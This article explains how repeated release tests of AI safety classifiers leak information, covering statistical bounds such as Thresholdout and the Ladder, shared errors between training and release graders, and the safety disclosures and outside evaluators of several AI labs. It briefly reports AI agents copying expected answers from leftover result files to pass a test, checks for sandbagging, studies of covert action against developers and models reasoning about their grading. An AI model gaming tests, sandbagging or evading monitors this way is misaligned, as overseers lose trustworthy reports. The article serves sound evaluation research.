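A labelled sample from the final model gives a sound result the first time. If the model fails, though, the developer will use the result to repair it and then ask for another test. After enough rounds, the release test becomes part of the optimisation, even if the evaluator started with new prompts and a held-out classifier.

The results of repeated release tests can leak information about the particular test prompts and about the classifier's mistakes. Statisticians have worked out how to limit leaks about the prompts.

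### Counting the possible models

Suppose that an evaluator draws n test prompts at random, keeps them secret, and tells the developer only whether each model passed. The measured rate is the share of the n replies that the classifier flags. The long-run rate is the share it would flag on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. For a model built without any knowledge of the test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two rates differ by more than ε:

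P(|measured rate − long-run rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

A model repaired after a failed test does depend on the test prompts, so the inequality no longer applies directly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, solve this by counting:

1. Hold everything about the developer's method fixed except the evaluator's answers. Each sequence of answers then leads to one particular model.
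2. There are at most 2^k sequences of k pass/fail answers, so there are at most 2^k possible final models. In principle, someone could list them all before drawing the test prompts.
3. Hoeffding's inequality applies to every model on that list. The chance that at least one of them has an error above ε is at most 2^k times the chance for a single model.
4. Setting 2^k × 2e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

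ε = √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05, the bound grows as follows:

| Earlier answers (k) | Error bound with 2,000 prompts | Prompts needed to keep the bound at 3.0 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 points | 2,000 |
| 10 | 5.2 points | about 5,800 |
| 100 | 13.5 points | about 39,600 |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare, but the same counting works with the exact bound for a sample with no failures. If the classifier flags none of 2,000 replies from a model that has had no earlier tests, the model's long-run rate of flagged replies is at most 0.15%. That limit rises to 0.5% after ten pass/fail answers and to about 3.6% after 100.

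These are worst cases. The bound is much lower under the common practice of stopping at the first pass, because the only possible history before each new test is an unbroken run of failures. After 100 failures, only 101 models could have reached the test, so the bound is 4.6 points instead of 13.5. It would be the same if the developer had built all 101 models before testing any of them, a case that *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts with adaptive testing. Dwork and colleagues generalise this idea in SparseValidate, a method that limits the total number of questions and sets a smaller limit on the answers that are supposed to be rare. With m questions and at most B rare answers, there are at most about m^B possible histories, usually far fewer than 2^m.

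### The reusable holdout

Pass or fail is little help to someone trying to repair a model. Dwork and colleagues therefore also designed Thresholdout, which returns a number but reveals little about the test items. It needs two sets of prompts, one that the developer can use freely and a "holdout" set that only the evaluator sees. Applied to failure rates, it works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a tolerance, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget B of disagreements.
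2. The developer submits a model together with its failure rate on the developer's own prompts.
3. The evaluator measures the failure rate on the holdout set and compares the two, after adding a little random noise to the tolerance.
4. If the rates agree within the tolerance, the evaluator returns the developer's own figure. The developer learns only that the two are close.
5. If they disagree, the evaluator returns the holdout figure with random noise added and subtracts one from the budget.
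6. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that no single test item has much effect on any answer. The developer therefore can't tune a model to individual items. Since agreement reveals almost nothing, the number of questions the developer can ask grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them expose a disagreement.

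Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with nothing to learn. Each of 10,000 holdout items had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and holdout data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

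The proof requires far more data than the experiment. For 100 questions, ten disagreements and an error of at most 5 points, the main theorem requires about 55 million holdout items. Drawing a new set for each of the 100 tests would take only about 166,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they ran the experiment with much less noise. An evaluator who also uses less noise is relying on the experiment rather than the guarantee.

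Thresholdout is also poorly suited to some release decisions. A tolerance of 4 points is useless if the limit is a failure rate of 1%. After hardening, a model may hardly ever fail on the developer's own prompts but still fail on the holdout set, so disagreements would be common and the budget would run out quickly. A one-sided version, which reacts only when the developer's figure is too optimistic, saves some of the budget in other cases but not in this one, because here the figure is too optimistic.

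### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, deal with a similar problem at Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predictions again and again, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission did on hidden labels. Their method publishes a new score only when it is clearly better than the last:

1. Choose a step size η.
2. Measure the error rate of each new submission on the hidden items.
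3. If it is lower than the participant's best published rate by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best rate again.

An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times. Most answers therefore repeat the previous one, and the counting argument involves far fewer histories. With k submissions and n items, the error of the Ladder grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas publishing every score can make the error grow like √(k/n). To demonstrate the difference, Blum and Hardt submitted random guesses and combined the ones that happened to score well. With ordinary scores, the combination appeared much better than chance on the 4,000 leaderboard items but was no better than chance on 8,000 others. With the Ladder, the apparent gain was no larger than expected by chance.

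They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder changed a few places among the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a sound ranking. Evidence that it prevents overfitting has to come from the theory and the random guesses.

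The Ladder's guarantee is weak for a safety test of ordinary size. With 2,000 items and 100 submissions, it allows an error of more than 25 points whatever the step size, which is worse than the 13.5 points for plain pass/fail answers. The Ladder becomes attractive with many thousands of submissions and a much larger test set. Its guarantee also covers only the best submission so far. If a repair makes a model worse, the developer sees the old, better figure again, so the published figure cannot replace a test of the model about to be released.

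Submitters can get around the limit by pooling what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Two teams at the same company, or two models that share a training pipeline, should therefore count as one participant.

### New prompts, same classifier

All of these methods limit only the first of two errors:

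measured rate − true rate = (measured rate − long-run rate) + (long-run rate − true rate)

The first bracket contains sampling error and overfitting to the test prompts. The second contains the classifier's systematic mistakes, because the long-run rate is still the rate at which the classifier assigns the label "harmful". If the evaluator writes new prompts for every test, the first bracket returns to its value for an untested model. The second doesn't change, so new prompts don't solve the problem of using the same classifier for both search and release.

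An invented example shows how retesting can still make matters worse. A developer's model has failed, and each attempted repair has one of three results. In 5% of attempts the repair works. In 1% the model remains harmful but in a form that the release classifier misses, and in the other 94% the model fails again. The evaluator uses new prompts each time, enough of them to make sampling error negligible, and reports only pass or fail. The developer releases the first model that passes:

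| Tests allowed | Safe model released | Harmful model released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 83% |
| 10 | 38% | 8% | 54% |
| No limit | 83% | 17% | 0% |

The chance of releasing a harmful model rises from 1% to 17%, although the developer never saw a test prompt or tried to deceive the classifier. One in six passes is false however many tests are allowed, so allowing fewer tests reduces false passes only by reducing all passes.

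Richer feedback could make that ratio worse. If the evaluator returned the flagged replies, the developer could use them for hardening, which rewards failures the classifier misses as much as real repairs.

### Why reuse did little damage in image classification

There is good evidence that reusing a test set is less dangerous than the theory suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran a wide range of old and new models on the new images.

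Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. The newest models lost less than older ones, which is evidence against reuse as the cause, since their designers had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test sets. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. When they built an ImageNet test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

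In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle scores each submission on two parts of a test set but shows participants only one of the scores until the competition ends. The two scores usually agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, any overfitting typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of competitions, says its authors were "deeply surprised" by these findings.

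*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one of several possible explanations. If competing models make similar predictions, testing many of them is less like testing many independent guesses. Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers who care only whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect using the Ladder without knowing it.

#### Does this carry over to direct optimisation?

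Some of the reassuring evidence from Kaggle probably applies to release tests, since a developer who submits five models over several months, each repaired by general means, is working much like a Kaggle participant. Automated search provides some reassuring evidence too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines software that tunes a learning algorithm's settings to improve a validation score, and finds no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of runs. The other 40% or so show some, which is less reassuring when a single run decides a release.

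Small test sets are one reason for caution. Most of the outliers in the Kaggle study had test sets of only 90 to 209 items, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum. HarmBench has 400 text requests, and for a test of that size the counting bound after ten pass/fail answers is 11.5 points. A large test can also be less reliable than its item count suggests. One outlier had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A safety test with 4,000 prompts written from seven templates would have the same weakness.

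Most Kaggle participants were trying to solve the task and used the score to check their progress, whereas an automated search or a training run optimises the score at every step. The random-label experiment and Blum and Hardt's random guesses both show large errors when a procedure selects directly on test results. Safety tests also usually have only two labels, and theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* finds that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many labels.

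Finally, the Kaggle comparison couldn't have detected overlap, because the public and private scores used the same set of labels. If those labels had contained a systematic mistake that participants had learned to exploit, the two scores would still have agreed. The studies therefore provide strong evidence about the first bracket in the formula above but none about the second.

The image study also offers only limited reassurance for release decisions. The models kept their ranking, but accuracy fell by more than ten points because of small differences in how people had chosen the images. A release rule with a fixed limit depends on a model's score rather than its rank, so a similar change in how the evaluator picks prompts could move a model across the limit.

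### Rules for repeated testing

**Sealed prompts.** The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. An evaluator can partly do this by storing the prompts where neither the developer nor the optimiser can read them. This precaution can fail by accident. In an early version of the contract-review system that Wahi describes, agents found old result files in their workspace, read the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases, but the same instructions passed only 68.1% once the files were removed. Wahi noticed the copying because one case had a faulty reference answer that no real analysis would produce, and he now plants such cases deliberately to detect it.

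Secrecy makes failures harder to fix because the developer can't reproduce them or challenge false positives. The evaluator can reduce this difficulty by publishing the definition of harm and a separate set of examples, drawn in the same way as the sealed ones and labelled by people, so that the developer can practise on realistic material.

Limiting the number of submissions is most useful when the test set is small. With 10,000 or more varied prompts, the Kaggle evidence suggests that a few extra tests do little damage to the first bracket. But a limit also makes it harder to release a safe model. In the invented example, going from ten tests to three cuts the chance of doing so from 38% to 14%. A developer may also respond to a strict limit by making the model refuse far more than it should, to be sure of passing, so the evaluator should test for needless refusals at the same time.

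**Coarse feedback.** The counting argument gives this choice a price. For 2,000 prompts and ten earlier tests, the bounds are:

| What the developer learns from each test | Possible answers | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 5.2 points |
| Pass, or the worst of seven kinds of harm | 8 | 7.8 points |
| The exact number of flagged replies | 2,001 | 14.1 points |

Naming the worst kind of harm seems a good trade-off. The developer learns where to look, and the bound grows much less than it would with an exact count, from which the developer mostly learns how much more improvement is needed. A list of the prompts that failed reveals far more. After just one such list, the bound is 59 points, which gives no protection.

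Wahi's system returns only the overall pass rate on its held-out cases. In the largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this his best evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. The same kind of judge also scored the held-out cases, so even a much larger set would not have corrected that judge's errors.

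Release-test transcripts should generally stay out of training data. They are the most useful feedback for repairing a model, but training on them is the quickest way to make a test unreliable, because it teaches the model about the exact prompts and what the classifier flags. Still, withholding every transcript would be irresponsible if one revealed a dangerous failure. A workable compromise is to have a person confirm the failure, hand over the transcript, and remove that prompt and its close variants from future release tests. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly suggests that whole test sets can become validation sets after each round. This keeps old prompts useful, but someone has to keep writing new ones.

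Checking the training data for copied test prompts takes little effort and is worth doing. Whenever the optimiser adds text to the instructions, Wahi's system checks it for runs of about ten words copied from a training case. This kind of check misses paraphrases, so it can't replace restricting who sees the transcripts.

Once a developer has used a classifier's verdicts to repair a model, either in training or to choose between candidate models, the evaluator should stop treating that classifier as held out. HarmBench bans optimisation against its test classifier for this reason. The developer can keep using the old classifier for search and routine monitoring, but the release test needs a second classifier that makes different errors.

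Replacing the classifier is the only one of the five rules that deals directly with the second bracket, but it is expensive. Good classifiers with different lineages are scarce, and each replacement needs new human labels to measure its error rates. Results from before and after the switch also aren't directly comparable, so the evaluator should run both classifiers for one round to show how much of any change comes from the switch. A single pass/fail answer reveals too little to justify replacing the classifier each time. The case for replacing it is much stronger once its flagged transcripts have been returned for training. If no suitable replacement exists, people can label a new random sample of the repaired model's outputs, which costs more per test but doesn't require another classifier.

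## Who runs the release test and what developers and laws require

An evaluator must know which classifiers the developer has already used on a model to choose a release classifier that makes different errors. Outsiders get most of this information from system cards and model cards, in which developers summarise how they tested a new model. These cards include many failure rates but much less information about the classifiers used to measure them.

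### Google's graders

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5*, a technical report from 2025, describes automated red teaming as a game between attacker models and the target. Prompted Gemini models write the attacks. Other Gemini models, some prompted and some fine-tuned, score the results, and those scores are the attackers' reward. On this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the policy on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attackers, judges and target all belong to the same model family, so these percentages could include scoring errors that the attackers learned to exploit. Google had other evaluations to inform its release decision.

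Gemini models may also have learned from a related judge. During reinforcement learning, part of the reward for Gemini's replies came from a "critic", a prompted model that grades replies against written rubrics. Google doesn't say whether the critic and the red-team judges had the same base model or instructions.

The table compares the safety sections of that report with two later Google DeepMind documents, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

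| | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader in the main safety tests | Automated, model not stated | Automated, model not stated | Automated, model not stated |
| Grader in automated red teaming | Prompted and fine-tuned Gemini models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Role of graders in training | Judges reward the attackers, and a critic rewards the target | A critic gives feedback to the target; link to the test graders not stated | Not stated |
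| Same grader used as a deployed filter? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human review of automated results | Flagged content | Flagged content | Flagged content |

The newer cards are also hard to use because they refer readers to older ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for its approach to evaluation. That card refers them to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, then *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, then the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and finally the Gemini 3 Pro card. A reader who wants to know how Google evaluated a model from September 2026 ends up with a description from November 2025.

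In all three documents in the table, Google reports that its manual review found the losses to be "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. These are quite different findings, because a harmful reply that isn't egregious is still a failure of the target model. Google doesn't report how many losses fell into each category or how many replies people read, so outsiders can't calculate the classifier's precision.

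Reviewers of flagged content could discover that an apparent decline, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash's 1.17 percentage points on the automated test of text replies, came from false alarms. They couldn't check an apparent improvement in the same way, because harmful replies that the classifier misses aren't flagged. Gemini 3 Pro did 10.4 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and part of that gain could come from harmful replies that the classifier had begun to miss. Google keeps refining its automated evaluations to reduce both false alarms and misses, so it warns that scores in different model cards aren't comparable. A revised grader may well make fewer of the old mistakes, but the cards don't include its error rates.

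Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model from autumn 2026, came with much longer documentation. The contents list of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage directly relevant to overlap. Google monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. To keep this monitoring useful, Google writes, "we avoid training directly against our monitors", and it also avoids using the monitors' outputs as a training signal.

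This is a clear commitment to keep classifiers that monitor a model's reasoning and actions out of optimisation, but it may not extend to the graders that label harmful content. Google does use the monitors' signals in what it calls hardening efforts, which include repairing weaknesses in training environments. That could still indirectly push the model to behave in ways the monitors miss, though probably much less than a reward would.

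### Assurance evaluations

Since its first Gemini report, Google has distinguished between tests for improving a model and tests for making decisions about it. That report, in a passage reprinted in HackerNoon's *Gemini*, described "development evaluations" as a tool for "hill-climbing" during training and "assurance evaluations" as a tool for governance and review.

By the time of Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind was calling assurance evaluations its "arms-length" internal evaluations, which it conducted separately from the model development team to inform release decisions. Google shared high-level findings with that team but withheld the individual prompts to prevent overfitting. It also gave findings to the teams deploying the models, who used them to plan protections such as safety filters, and reported the results to its Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review.

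This arrangement protects the prompts well, especially if "high-level findings" means only the worst category of harm. But Google doesn't identify the grader in its account of these evaluations. A Gemini model with the same policy instructions as the red-team judges would probably repeat many of their mistakes, even if different staff ran it on secret prompts.

The current wording is less specific. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists four types of evaluation: training and development evaluations, human red teaming, automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists the same four, and thezvi describes a similar mix for Argon. Assurance evaluations are no longer listed. Part of the old description now applies to human red teaming: specialist teams outside model development carry it out, and high-level findings go back to the model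 team. The Gemini 3 Pro and 3.7 Flash cards no longer include the statement about held-out prompts.

The cards no longer let readers confirm that the prompts used for release decisions stay hidden from developers. Google may still run assurance evaluations, since Google DeepMind describes the list as incomplete. Both cards mention "launch thresholds" for child safety, which the models met, but don't publish them, so readers can't tell whether a small classification error could have changed the outcome.

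Google has also begun to use prompts that it doesn't control. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body. As with the held-out prompts, this protects only the questions, not the method used to score the answers.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

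OpenAI's standard tests for disallowed content use an "autograder", which its *Evaluations hub* describes as a tool that automatically scores outputs, partly by checking that they aren't unsafe. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI also used challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming, according to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Requests like these make a test more realistic, but an autograder would still make the same mistakes when scoring the responses.

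One of the main results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the gain. If the classifier that identified refusals in this test also scored replies during that training, some of the 32.5-point gain could consist of replies that open like a refusal and then give help. The gain is much more convincing if people or an unrelated classifier scored the replies during training.

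OpenAI has disclosed something similar for its alignment tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company clarified which of these tests it had built after training, according to the card's change log. The same information about graders would help outside readers, because a classifier that didn't exist during training can't have supplied the reward, though it could still share errors with one that did.

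Anthropic has named a grader in at least one case. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by thezvi, quotes that model's system card on a check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic took 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade them. A researcher then followed up on every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a general concern score of at least 3 out of 10.

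Because the grader is named, readers can see that it came from the same developer as the target, and the random sample gives a fair picture of the transcripts. The low thresholds are sensible because they send doubtful cases to a person. But the researcher saw only what Sonnet had scored as suspicious, so this check couldn't reveal a blind spot the two Claude models shared.

In its summary of newer results for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and few needless refusals. Here too, readers would need to know the grader's recall on Opus 5's own replies to judge how far the harmlessness figure could be wrong.

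Meta writes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* that it tests against thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses, tracks how often the attempts succeed and works "to drive that number as low as possible". It also monitors live traffic with automated systems. Driving the number down is good engineering, but it can turn a measurement into a target without anyone intending it. The number then becomes weaker evidence for release, unless somebody checks it with a grader that the engineers weren't trying to satisfy. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind the decision to launch that model, so an auditor could start there and trace each result to its grader.

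xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes "a separate model" that grades whether Grok assisted or refused. Grok therefore doesn't grade its own replies, but the grader could still share its base model or training data. xAI also reused the refusal test from its Grok 4 card, a set of several thousand prompts in languages including English, Chinese and Arabic. A test that large and varied stays fairly reliable over a few reuses. But if xAI also kept the same grader, each new model gives training another chance to adapt to the grader's mistakes.

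### What laws and agreements ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and a set of "systemic" risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of human control. Developers who sign the code must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for these risks, in addition to running their own tests. The chapter makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer who searches early and can't find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

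The code's requirement is about who evaluates, so an evaluator could satisfy it while using a classifier that the developer had trained against. The chapter also calls for scientific rigour, including internal validity (roughly, that a test measures what it is supposed to measure), and one could argue that a grader the model has learned to satisfy fails that standard. The code doesn't mention graders explicitly, which weakens this argument.

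In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who checks that a developer followed its written procedure may find no problem with a shared classifier, because the procedure may specify it. Auditors could find harm that the classifier missed by having people label a fresh sample of outputs.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. SB 813 proposed that state-designated private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Rules like these can exclude an auditor with a conflict of interest, but keeping a compromised classifier out of an audit would require another rule about the tools auditors use.

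The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, is also voluntary. Under the accord, President Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report reprinted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The report says it was still unclear how these outsiders would be funded, how much access they would get and who they would report to.

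### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went further than the accord by promising to embed outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September 2026 to match this. Both companies have since made progress, but on different terms.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

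Anthropic later gave six researchers from METR, the nonprofit testing organisation, employee-level access to its internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of outside assessment. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly that it has removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

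The exception for model architecture could matter here, because a grader's base model is part of its lineage. METR could probably still report that two classifiers share a base model without describing either one's design.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get employee-level access. Their access depends on the assessment and can include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible staff.

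Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might covertly act against their developers' intentions. One claim the team will assess is that training did not reward such behaviour, and for this OpenAI will provide training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and records of interventions during training. Someone with these materials could also check whether a safety classifier used in the training reward was used again in the release test. That isn't Apollo's assignment, however, and an evaluator looking for covert behaviour could easily miss an ordinary grading error.

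Apollo's publication terms could also limit what it reports. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had also used the release grader to choose between two candidate models, and nobody had recorded this, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. As a safeguard, the terms let Apollo say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

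Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the dismissed employees said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear would make undocumented uses of a classifier harder to discover.

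### How banks check their models

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. A closer precedent for a release test is the way banks check their own statistical models, such as those that predict whether borrowers will repay.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on validating models, known as SR 11-7. The 2011 version generally called for validators who had neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. It treated this independence as a way to get validators' incentives right rather than an end in itself. Validators also had to be competent enough to find a model's weaknesses and influential enough to have them fixed. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically.

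The guidance also called for banks to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, and that information doesn't come from the model under test. But when a safety classifier passes a harmful reply, usually no later event reveals the mistake, so the classifier's decisions have to be compared with human labels instead.

Banks never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so a credit model's errors about them can go uncorrected for years. Unflagged outputs pose a similar problem, and an independent validation team that studied only the available outcomes would miss the error in both cases. The banking rules are a good model for incentives and authority, but an AI evaluator who adopted them would still need to collect labels that a bank often gets without extra work.

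### Does an outside evaluator solve the problem?

The case for outside evaluators is strong when the worry is a developer's motives. A developer with several graders can report only the most favourable grader's results. Its managers could also ignore a bad result or move a threshold just before launch. An outside evaluator with the right to publish makes all of this harder.

None of that changes the classifier's errors. If an outside firm uses a deployed filter's own classifier to test what gets past the filter, it will report zero failures, as the developer did in the earlier example. The firm's measurements still depend on that classifier, even though the firm is a separate organisation.

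An auditor could make this mistake in good faith by choosing a public classifier. They might pick WildGuard, which is well known and easy to obtain, because the developer didn't make it. But WildGuard would be one of the worst choices for testing the Self-RedTeam models, which were trained on its labels, and the auditor couldn't know this without a record of the developer's training. A standard public grader makes results comparable, but its popularity also makes it likely that somebody has already trained against it.

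Outside reviewers can remove much of this difficulty if they read a random sample of the outputs without seeing the classifier's verdicts and don't simply take their definition of harm from the classifier's instructions.

The following facts would let an auditor judge whether a release test is independent in its errors:

1. **Every classifier used on the target model**, with its version, base model, instructions and threshold, and the sources of its texts and labels. The list should cover the search, the data filter, the training reward, the deployed filter and the release test.
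2. The ways in which each classifier's verdicts influenced the model. Training is the obvious one, but engineers may also have used the verdicts to choose between checkpoints or to decide which failures to repair.
3. When the release classifier first scored any version of the model, how many release tests came before the final one, and what the developer learned from each.
4. The release classifier's recall and false-positive rate on the final model's outputs, with the number of human labels behind them.
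5. How the software treats empty replies, unreadable verdicts and answers too long for the classifier, since such faults can turn a harmful reply into a pass.
6. The limit for release, the date on which the developer set it, and who had the authority to make an exception.
7. **The saved outputs themselves**, both flagged and unflagged, so that the auditor can draw a random sample and have people label it.

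Developers have good reason to withhold classifier names and transcripts from the public, since publishing them would help attackers learn which classifier to practise against. This is a poor reason to withhold them from an embedded evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator could publish a short conclusion, such as whether the release classifier had any earlier role and how many harmful replies it missed in a human-labelled sample.

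### The missing case

There appears to be no public record of a release decision that went wrong because of a shared classifier. The experiments described earlier show that the parts of the problem are real, but the closest example, MART, was a research system, and no launch is known to have depended on its figures.

Public disputes about release tests have mostly concerned other faults. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether GPT-6 Astra did well on an alignment evaluation for the right reasons. It discusses cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded, which is closer to test recognition than to classifier overlap. The critique also shows how little data outsiders have. OpenAI hadn't published how often GPT-5.6 Sol behaved correctly in the runs where it had reasoned about grading, so the critique approximates that figure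 from a related one.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence about whether shared errors change release decisions. They may rarely do so, because developers also use human red-teamers and review the worst outputs by hand. But if the release test and the deployed filter miss the same harm, the published cards don't contain enough information for outsiders to notice.

To establish a case, an investigator would first have to show that an accurate measurement would have reversed the release decision. Suppose a developer's limit was 1% harmful outputs and its classifier measured 0.4%. People then label a random 3,000 of the saved outputs from the release test and find 60 harmful, or 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 2.6%. The model should therefore have failed under the developer's own rule.

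The investigator would then have to show that overlap was the reason. If the classifier raised no false alarms, its recall on the final model must have been about 20%. Human labels from before hardening would show whether recall used to be higher. A fall from 90%, for example, could mean that training had left behind the failures the classifier missed, or that the remaining failures were harder for any classifier to recognise. To check, the investigator could score the outputs from before and after hardening with a held-out classifier. If that classifier's recall had fallen much less, overlap would be the more likely explanation.

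All of this requires saved outputs from before and after hardening, a dated record of each classifier's uses, and a release limit fixed in advance. An embedded evaluator could ask for these during a model's development. Years later, the developer may have deleted the outputs or retired the classifier.
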